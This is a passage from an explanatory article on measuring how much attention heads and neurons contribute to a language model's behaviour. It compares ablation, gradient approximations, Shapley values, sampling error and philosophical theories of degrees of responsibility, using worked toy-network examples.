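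Researchers can also filter out general-purpose components before testing the ranking. In *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues looked for neurons that help models answer questions about national customs. They took each neuron's score and subtracted its score on the same answer options with the question deleted. They also discarded neurons that scored highly on reading exercises whose answer was a country's name. Suppressing the remaining neurons, fewer than 1% of the total, lowered performance on tests of cultural knowledge by up to 30% but had little effect on general language tests.

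### Scores that change between runs

Some methods score all the heads together instead of one at a time. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) gave every attention head a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies its output. They kept the network's weights fixed and adjusted all the gates at once to make the right answers as likely as possible. They did this twice, once with a slight pressure to open the gates and once with a slight pressure to close them. A head is *facilitating* if its gate stays open despite the pressure to close, *interfering* if its gate stays closed despite the pressure to open, and *irrelevant* if its gate follows the pressure both times.

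They repeated the fitting with ten random seeds for each of four Llama models on three tasks. Across all the tasks, 84.0% of heads were facilitating or interfering in at least one seed. Far fewer had the same role in every seed. The table gives the range over the four models for facilitating heads:

| Task | Facilitating in at least one seed | Facilitating in all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 68–73% | 0.7–1.5% |
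| Common sense | 57–75% | 3–19% |
| Mathematics | 74–81% | 18–38% |

Redundancy would produce this pattern. The five-head network needs only one of A and B, so pressure to close the gates would shut the other, and which one it shuts could depend on the seed. C, D and F would stay open every time. The heads that are facilitating in every seed would then be those with positive ablation scores, while the heads facilitating in at least one seed would also include A and B. Nam and colleagues similarly conclude that the models contain several sets of heads, each sufficient for a task.

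Noise in the fitting could also move heads in and out of the list, and the number of heads that qualify at least once can only grow with more seeds. Only ablating heads together would confirm that they are redundant. Nam and colleagues ran a deletion-style test, in which removing facilitating heads made the right answers less likely, removing interfering heads made them more likely, and removing irrelevant heads had almost no effect. But they ran it with the fitted gates in place, the same context in which they had calculated the scores.

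### Gradient approximations

Ablating every neuron separately takes one run per neuron for each prompt, so researchers often estimate the effects from gradients. Yamamoto and colleagues derive their score by assuming that the output keeps changing at the same rate as a neuron's activation falls all the way to zero:

P(activation as it is) − P(activation zero) ≈ activation × gradient.

One backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all the neurons, which saves a lot of computation. *Attribution patching* applies the same idea to patching, using the difference between the clean and corrupted activations instead of the activation itself.

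The gradient estimate is poor when the curve is far from straight. Suppose the logit difference on a dilemma is 4 and a head contributes 5 of it. Ablating the head lowers the probability of honesty from 0.98 to 0.27, a drop of 0.71. But the curve is almost flat near 0.98, so the gradient estimate is only 0.09. Another head contributes 1 on a dilemma where the logit difference is 0.5. Its true and estimated effects are both 0.24. The estimates therefore rank the second head above the first, although its true effect is only about a third as large.

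*Integrated gradients* reduce this error by averaging the gradient at several points between the two states. For the first head, the average slope between logit differences of −1 and 4 is 0.143, and multiplying it by 5 gives the correct answer of 0.71. In a real network, many other activations also change between the two states, so the result is still an approximation. This example would not need the correction if the metric were the logit difference, because each head's contribution is added directly to the total.

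Different approximations can produce very different rankings. Li and Subramani compared integrated gradients with *relevance patching*, which replaces the gradient with another signal passed backwards through the network. The average rank correlation between the two methods' scores on the same prompt was 0.36. They also measured the overlap between circuits, defined as the shared components as a fraction of all those in either circuit. The overlap was 0.23 between the two methods' circuits for the same task, but 0.56 between the circuits that integrated gradients found for two different tasks, so the choice of method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did.

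Saha Roy used gradients to nominate about 40 heads at each decision, then ablated each one individually to get exact scores. This is a sensible compromise, but it can miss an important head if the gradient estimate is too low to nominate it. A successful deletion test on the selected group, like that of Yamamoto and colleagues, shows that the group matters but not how to rank its members.

### Sampling error and close ranks

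Even exact scores come from a limited number of prompts. Huang ranked all 144 heads on one half of the copying prompts and again on the other half, and found a rank correlation of 0.974. At that correlation, a head typically moves nine or ten places between the halves. If every head swapped places with its neighbour, the correlation would still be 0.9997. A high rank correlation over a whole network is therefore weak evidence that the third head belongs above the fourth.

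An experimenter needs many prompts to tell which of two closely ranked components matters more. Suppose that the model is honest on 60.0% of 1,000 dilemmas with head M ablated and on 61.0% with head N ablated. The two ablated models give different answers on 100 of the dilemmas, and the model is honest on 45 of these with M ablated and on the other 55 with N ablated. The difference in honesty rates is 0.01, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.01 to 0.03, so M may not really matter more than N. At the same rates, it would take about 3,800 dilemmas for the interval to exclude zero. Testing both heads on the same dilemmas saves compute, because separate samples would need about 18,000 dilemmas for each head.

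Testing many heads also increases the chance that at least one estimate is badly wrong. The 738 prompts from the first section are enough to estimate only one probability. Asiaee recommends dividing the allowed 5% chance of error among all the components tested. For 144 heads, this requires 1,732 prompts. Estimating all 144 to within 0.005 instead of 0.05 would take about 173,000 prompts.

These numbers assume that the experimenter chooses the sample size in advance. If someone checks the results as they arrive and stops when one head takes the lead, ordinary confidence intervals are too narrow. Asiaee instead uses *confidence sequences*, which remain valid however often the experimenter looks. With 2,000 prompts for the names task, the simplest kind gave the recovery of circuits in GPT-2 small only to within about 0.07. Another kind, which is narrower when scores vary little between prompts,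 gave it to within about 0.005.

| Heads in the circuit | Estimated recovery |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.964 |
| 7 | 0.959 |
| 9 | 0.970 |
| 11 | 0.971 |
| 13 | 0.972 |

Even the narrower intervals are too wide to rank the last three circuits, and the intervals for 3 and 13 heads overlap slightly. We can be highly confident that all five circuits recover at least 90% of the behaviour, which is more useful to know than their order.

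### Which score predicts which intervention

Data can favour one measure once someone specifies which interventions they want to predict. Suppose an engineer will leave each component intact with probability q, independently of the others. The engineer wants to give each component a number so that the sum for the intact components, plus a constant, predicts v(S) with the smallest average squared error. Because the choices are independent, the best number for a component is the average of v when it is intact minus the average of v when it is ablated. This is the expected difference at q from the section on Shapley values.

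In the five-head network, A makes a difference on 40% of prompts when B is missing and on none otherwise, so its best score is 0.4 × (1 − q). C makes a difference only when D is intact, so its score is 0.35 × q. F's score is 0.25 whatever q is.

| Share of heads left intact | A | C | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.04 | **0.315** | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.175 | **0.25** |
| 10% | **0.36** | 0.035 | 0.25 |

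C ranks first if the engineer leaves more than about 71% of the heads intact, A ranks first below 37.5%, and F ranks first in between. In this network, the ablation scores therefore predict best when nearly every head stays intact, the restoration scores predict best when nearly every head is ablated, and the Shapley values predict best when about half are ablated. An experimenter can check this by ablating random sets of heads and comparing the scores' predictions with the results.

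No such experiment can determine which value of q someone should care about. For an engineer who prunes half of a model's heads, the pruning sets q. But someone who wants to know why the intact model recommended confession isn't planning to remove anything. They can know every entry in the table and still not know whether A, whose removal alone would change nothing, deserves any credit.

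## What each measure says about a component's responsibility

Whether a causal-strength score is a head's share of responsibility for a behaviour depends partly on what people mean when they ask how much the head contributed. They could be asking

- what would change if someone removed it,
- what it can bring about,
- how much of the outcome to credit to it.

*Responsibility* is a purely causal word here. Nobody is blaming a neuron.

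### Three questions about one head

With head B intact, the two-head model from the first section answers honestly on 90 of 100 dilemmas when head A is on and on 60 when A is off. Each measure supports a different claim about A, based on either these results or the full set of coalition values.

| Question | Measure | Score | What the score supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
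| Removal | Difference | 0.30 | Ablating A costs 30 honest answers per 100 dilemmas, on balance. | A produces 30% of the honest answers. |
| Removal | Ratio | 1.5 | Honest answers are 1.5 times as common with A on. | A is 1.5 times as important as B. |
| Removal | PN | 0.36 | Of the 90 honest answers with A on, 32 depended on A. | Other heads produced the remaining 58 without A's help. |
| Production | PS | 0.80 | Of the 40 dilemmas without an honest answer when A is off, switching A on fixes 32. | A is enough by itself. |
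| Production | Causal power | 0.75 | A would succeed 75% of the time if it acted independently of other causes and never prevented honesty. | A would succeed 75% of the time without B. |
| Production | Gain with B ablated | 0.20 | A adds 20 honest answers per 100 when B is missing. | The intact model would lose 20 without A. |
| Removal and production | PNS | 0.32 | On 32 dilemmas per 100, the answer is honest with A on and not with A off. | Ablating A lowers the honesty rate by 32 points. |
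| Credit | Shapley value | 0.25 | A gets 0.25 of the 0.40 gain from having both heads, averaged over the orders of adding them. | Ablating A would lower the honesty rate by 25 points. |

The statement about causal power fails because A's power changes to (0.7 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.4 when B is missing, so the two heads don't act independently.

A score's meaning depends on the experiment as well as the formula. The difference measures the effect of removing A if the experimenter ablates A in the intact network, and what A produces without B if the experimenter restores A while B is ablated. Only the Shapley value divides a total among components, and using it that way requires accepting its rule for the division. Philosophers, lawyers and psychologists have proposed other rules for grading responsibility, and some of these rules are easy to apply to attention heads.

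### How far a component is from being decisive

Ablation gives A a score of 0 in the five-head network because B can replace it, although A does the same work as B. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, give partial responsibility to causes like A. They count how many other things would have to change before the outcome depended on the cause. If the smallest such number is k, the cause's *degree of responsibility* is

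1 / (k + 1).

Anything that isn't a cause of the outcome gets 0.

The main example is an election. If Mr. B wins 6–5, each of his six voters could have changed the result alone, so k is 0 and each has a degree of 1. If he wins 11–0, five other people would have to switch sides before any one vote became decisive, so k is 5 and each voter has a degree of 1/6. The degrees add up to 6 in the close election and about 1.8 in the landslide. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, reports that the definition matches, at least qualitatively, how people allocate responsibility.

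In a network, the changes are ablations of other heads. On the 40% of prompts where either A or B is enough, the experimenter has to ablate B before A becomes decisive, so A's degree is 1/2. C and D have a degree of 1 on the 35% of prompts that need both, and F has a degree of 1 on its 25%. Here are the averages over all prompts, next to the earlier scores:

| Head | Ablated from the intact network | Restored with the others ablated | Shapley value | Degree of responsibility |
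|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| B | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.35 | 0 | 0.175 | 0.35 |
| D | 0.35 | 0 | 0.175 | 0.35 |
| F | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Sum | 0.95 | 1.05 | 1 | 1.35 |

The degree of responsibility ranks the heads in the same order as ablation but, unlike ablation, doesn't make A and B look useless. It matches the Shapley value for A and B and the ablation score for C and D. The scores add up to more than 1 because the C-and-D prompts count twice.

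On a single prompt, a head with a degree of 1/3 becomes decisive only after the experimenter ablates two others. Chockler and Halpern suggest using degrees to check fault tolerance, since a system is fragile if any component has a high degree. An average over prompts doesn't show how many ablations a head needs, because an average of 0.20 could come from a head that is decisive on a fifth of the prompts or from one that always needs four others removed first. A paper should therefore report how often each degree occurs.

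Degrees of responsibility also take a lot of computation. For one head of GPT-2 small on one prompt, an experimenter might have to try 143 single ablations of other heads, then 10,153 pairs, then 477,191 triples. Chockler and Halpern prove that calculating them is computationally hard in general.

*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) objects that the degree of responsibility depends only on the smallest group a cause belongs to. Suppose that a behaviour occurs if head S is intact, or if T1 and T2 are both intact. An experimenter can eliminate it only by ablating S together with either T1 or T2. Each head becomes decisive after one other head is ablated, so all three have a degree of 1/2, even though S belongs to both pairs and T1 and T2 belong to only one each. The Shapley values are 2/3 for S and 1/6 for each of the others. This is a good reason not to use degrees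 of responsibility to choose which head to study first.

Their definition does have one advantage over all the scores in the table, because it can distinguish the assassin who poisoned the king from the one who never fired. In a similar case that Chockler and Halpern discuss, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it otherwise. To test Suzy's throw, they hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle. The bottle then survives if Suzy doesn't throw, so her degree of responsibility is 1. Billy's rock could have shattered the bottle only by hitting it, which it never did, so his degree is 0.

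An experimenter can freeze a name mover's dormant backup at its output from the intact run, much as Gong and colleagues did, and then ablate the name mover. If the backup wrote nothing in the intact run, the right answer disappears, and the name mover scores 1 and the backup scores 0.

The frozen network is arguably unrealistic, because the backup would normally respond. Chockler and Halpern consider the same objection to the rock example. Billy never misses, so holding his miss fixed while Suzy doesn't throw describes a situation that couldn't arise. If we exclude such situations, Suzy's degree of responsibility falls to 1/2 and Billy's remains 0. The name mover's score likewise depends on whether the experimenter accepts the frozen network as a fair test, but the backup's score is 0 either way.

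Chockler and Halpern also define a *degree of blame*, which is a person's expected degree of responsibility, given what they believed before acting. If ten marksmen fire and only one has a live bullet, that marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the rest have 0. If each believed that all ten were equally likely to have the live bullet, each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Averaging a head's degree of responsibility over prompts uses the same arithmetic, but the result isn't a degree of blame because the probabilities describe a dataset instead of anybody's beliefs. Chockler and Halpern add that neither definition is enough to settle moral questions, because both leave out intentions and available alternatives.

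### Contributions to a joint cause

Many lawyers and philosophers deny that causation comes in degrees. Kaiserman (2016), in *Cause and Context*, agrees but thinks that contributions to a cause come in degrees. He compares this to two people surrounding a tree by joining hands. The tree is either surrounded or not, but the person with longer arms contributes more to surrounding it. Similarly, a driver's drunkenness and a rainstorm may cause a crash together, with the drunkenness contributing more. Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees, whom Kaiserman quotes, go further and treat causal efficacy itself as a matter of degree.

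Kaiserman measures a cause's contribution by how close it came to guaranteeing the effect alone. If C1, ..., Cn together caused E, the contribution of Ci is

P(E | Ci) / [P(E | C1) + ... + P(E | Cn)].

Suppose the probability of a crash is 0.3 given drunkenness and 0.1 given rain. Dividing each probability by their sum gives drunkenness a contribution of 0.75 and rain 0.25. The numerator is the Pearl-Halpern measure, p1, which Sprenger considers appealing for attributing an event to one of its causes.

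The formula also applies to overdetermined outcomes. In Kaiserman's example, a committee votes unanimously not to replace old equipment, which later injures an employee. The chair has two votes and the three other members have one each, so three of the five votes are enough. No member could have changed the result alone, but the chair seems to have contributed more. Kaiserman lists the smallest groups that could have carried the motion: the chair with any one other member, and the three others without the chair. If each member was equally likely to vote either way, the probability of the injury is 0.875 given the chair's vote and 0.625 given another member's. In each group that includes the chair, the chair therefore contributes 0.875/1.5, or about 0.58, and the other member contributes about 0.42. In the group without the chair, each member contributes 1/3.

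Applying this to heads would give a number to each head in the minimal sets that Watson and colleagues list, such as {G, R1} and {G, R2} in the example where G works with either R1 or R2. If each head is intact half the time, the behaviour has a probability of 0.75 when G is intact and 0.5 when R1 is intact, so G contributes 0.6 and R1 contributes 0.4 to the first set. The split between G and R2 in the second set is the same.

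In the five-head network, A and B are each sufficient on their prompts, so each contributes 1 to a separate set. C and D belong to the same set and contribute 1/2 each. The averages over prompts are 0.40 each for A and B, 0.175 each for C and D, and 0.25 for F. They add up to 1.40 because contributions add up to 1 only within a single set. Kaiserman's formula therefore gives each redundant head full credit and divides credit among jointly required heads, while Chockler and Halpern's does the opposite.

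The philosopher Carolina Sartorio uses a reversal of this kind to argue against degrees of causation. *Degrees of Token Causality* (Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg, 2026) describes her puzzle, in which two assassins fire at the same moment. In one scenario either bullet alone would have killed the victim, and in the other both were needed. The bullets contribute more in the first scenario if a cause's degree depends on how close it comes to being sufficient, but more in the second if it depends on how close it comes to being necessary. Sartorio sees no general way to choose between the two criteria.

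Illari and colleagues accept the conflict but argue that degrees can be useful without being unique. Nutrition researchers use competing scores for diet quality and still agree that a poor diet causes chronic disease. Exercise can change the probability, timing and severity of an episode of low blood glucose, and a patient can choose which of these to act on. This reply is convincing for heads, because an engineer can use both A's score of 0 on removal and its score of 0.40 on production. It doesn't help someone who insists on a single number for A's responsibility.

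A cause's contribution on Kaiserman's measure also depends on what we treat as background. If drunkenness contributes 0.6 to a crash when the rain is the only other cause we count, it contributes much less once we also count the tyres and the slope of the road. In a network, an experimenter who treats D as background would call C the only cause of the behaviour, with a contribution of 1.

The contributions also depend on how often features fire. Suppose that the behaviour needs two learned features, U and V, which fire independently, U on 10% of prompts and V on 90%. The probability of the behaviour is then 0.9 given U and 0.1 given V. On a prompt where both fire, U therefore contributes 0.9 and V contributes 0.1, even though ablating either one would eliminate the behaviour.

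### Giving more credit to unusual causes

Most people would credit U as well. If somebody drops a lit match in a forest, we say that the match caused the fire, even though the fire also needed oxygen, because oxygen is always there. Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and actual causal strength*, propose a formula for judgements like this one. They suggest that people imagine alternatives to what happened, and more readily imagine normal ones. When they imagine the cause absent, they check whether it was necessary, and when they imagine it present, they check whether it was sufficient. The strength of a cause C is therefore

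P(C absent) × necessity + P(C present) × sufficiency.

Necessity is judged in the actual situation, and sufficiency across the situations that might normally have occurred. The probabilities stand for how normal the cause is, which includes how common it is and whether it follows the rules. With one other cause, D, there are two simple cases:

| | Necessity | Sufficiency | Strength of C |
|---|---|---|---|
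| The effect needs both C and D | 1 | P(D) | 1 − P(C) × [1 − P(D)] |
| Either C or D is enough, and both occur | 0 | 1 | P(C) |

If the behaviour needs both a rare feature U and a common feature V, their strengths are 0.99 and 0.19. If either is enough, their strengths are 0.1 and 0.9. A rare feature therefore gets more credit than a common one when the behaviour needs both, and less when either is enough.

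The second prediction was new, and Icard and colleagues tested it in two experiments with American online workers. In one story from the first experiment, Suzy and Billy both enter a room with a motion detector. In some versions the detector goes off only if both of them are there, and in others it goes off if at least one of them is. Suzy is always supposed to be there, but Billy is supposed to be there only in some versions. Each participant read one version of one of four stories, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with a statement such as "Billy caused the motion detector to go off". The second experiment used four stories about unlikely events instead of broken rules. After excluding people who had misunderstood the story, the researchers analysed 426 responses in the first experiment and 370 in the second.

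| | Cause was abnormal | Cause was normal |
|---|---|---|
| Broken rules, both causes needed | 5.61 | 3.37 |
| Broken rules, either cause enough | 3.25 | 4.18 |
| Unlikely events, both causes needed | 5.58 | 4.58 |
| Unlikely events, either cause enough | 3.89 | 4.67 |

All four differences were statistically significant and in the predicted direction. When either cause was enough, participants rated Billy as less of a cause if he broke a rule. If they had simply been blaming him, they should have rated him as more of one. Causal judgements are therefore not just judgements of blame, although Icard and colleagues allow that blame may also play a part.

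The experiments support the direction of the effects better than they support the formula. If both causes are equally normal, with probability x, the formula gives 1 − x(1 − x) when the effect needs both and x when either is enough. The first value is larger by (1 − x)², so it is never lower than the second. But when Billy and Suzy both followed the rules, participants gave lower ratings when the effect needed both of them (3.37) than when either was enough (4.18).

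Illari and colleagues report other patterns that normality doesn't explain. In studies of team contests, participants rated each member's contribution from 0 to 100. When a team needed only one high score and three members achieved it, participants rated each of the three lower than a member who had succeeded alone. Chockler and Halpern's measure predicted such ratings closely. In another study, participants rated each business that dumped waste lower when more businesses did so, but they were no less confident in their ratings, so a low rating doesn't just indicate doubt.

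The normality formula does little to distinguish between attention heads, because they are always on. Both probabilities equal 1, so every head in the five-head network has a strength of 1 on each prompt where it plays a part, whether it is necessary or has a substitute. The formula is more informative about learned features, but Icard and colleagues intend it to describe how people judge causes, not what causal strength is. It may still help predict misunderstandings. A reader who learns that a rare feature and a common one jointly caused an answer may give most of the credit to the rare one, even if ablating either has the same effect. This is only a guess, because nobody in these experiments judged parts of a network.

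### Do the scores have to add up to one?

The best reason to require scores that add up to 1 is that some things have to be divided. A court that awards damages for an injury can't collect the full amount from each of two companies. Under Chockler and Halpern's rule, two companies whose actions were both necessary would each have a degree of 1, so using these degrees to set payments would charge for the injury twice. Kaiserman argues that a defendant should pay only in proportion to their contribution to causing the harm, which works because the contributions to a single joint cause add up to 1.

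Shares also make it easy to compare components of the same network, because they show how the total was divided, such as 20% to one head and 5% to another. Comparing components of different networks is harder, because shares depend on how many other components there are. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* points out that the degree of responsibility is instead designed for comparisons between models. A head with a degree of 1/2 is one ablation away from being decisive, whether the network has ten heads or a thousand.

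Sometimes the effect itself comes in parts. Kaiserman gives the example of someone who loses £500 when two companies break their contracts, one worth £100 and the other £400. We can divide this loss without a theory of responsibility. Logit contributions can be just as easy to divide. If two heads directly add 4 and 1 to the logit difference, and neither affects the other, the first contributed 80% of the increase.

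The division is less obvious if the behaviour is a yes/no event. Suppose the logit difference without these two heads is −4.5, so the model gives the honest answer only if both are intact. Each head now has a Shapley value of 1/2 and a degree of responsibility of 1, although one still adds four times as much as the other. Philosophers discuss a similar case in which one company emits 80% of the pollution in a river and another emits 20%. The first seems to have done more of the damage, but if the fish die only when the total exceeds 90% of its actual level, either company could have saved them by stopping. The first company's 80% share of the pollution is also its share of the responsibility for the dead fish only if we decide to divide responsibility that way.

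The case against requiring a fixed total rests on examples like this one. Each company could have saved all the fish, and each of the six voters in the 6–5 election could have changed the whole result. One voter's power to do so doesn't reduce another's. If the voters' shares have to add up to 1, each gets 1/6, which makes each voter's role look minor.

Pruning components because their shares are small can destroy a behaviour. If a behaviour needs 20 heads together, each has a Shapley value of 1/20, or 5%. An engineer who prunes every head with a share below 10% would remove all 20, even though removing any one of them would eliminate the behaviour.

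Shares aren't meant to predict the effects of removal, and they have to add up to one because they divide a total, not because causation requires it. One head can be decisive without preventing another from being decisive too. Researchers should therefore insist on a fixed total when they are dividing something, such as a gain in accuracy or a change in the logit difference. Otherwise, they can call both C and D fully responsible without contradiction.

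If a measure's scores don't have a fixed total, they can't be added to give a joint score. C and D each have an average degree of responsibility of 0.35. Adding these would give 0.70, but the behaviour depends on C and D for only 35% of prompts. The experimenter has to score the pair as a single component, which gives the correct figure of 0.35.

A causal score also can't settle moral responsibility, whether or not the score is a share. Illari and colleagues defend degrees of causation but agree with Sartorio on this point. In *Causal Proportions and Moral Responsibility*, Bernstein argues that the leading theories of causation can't capture the causal differences that matter to moral judgments of people.
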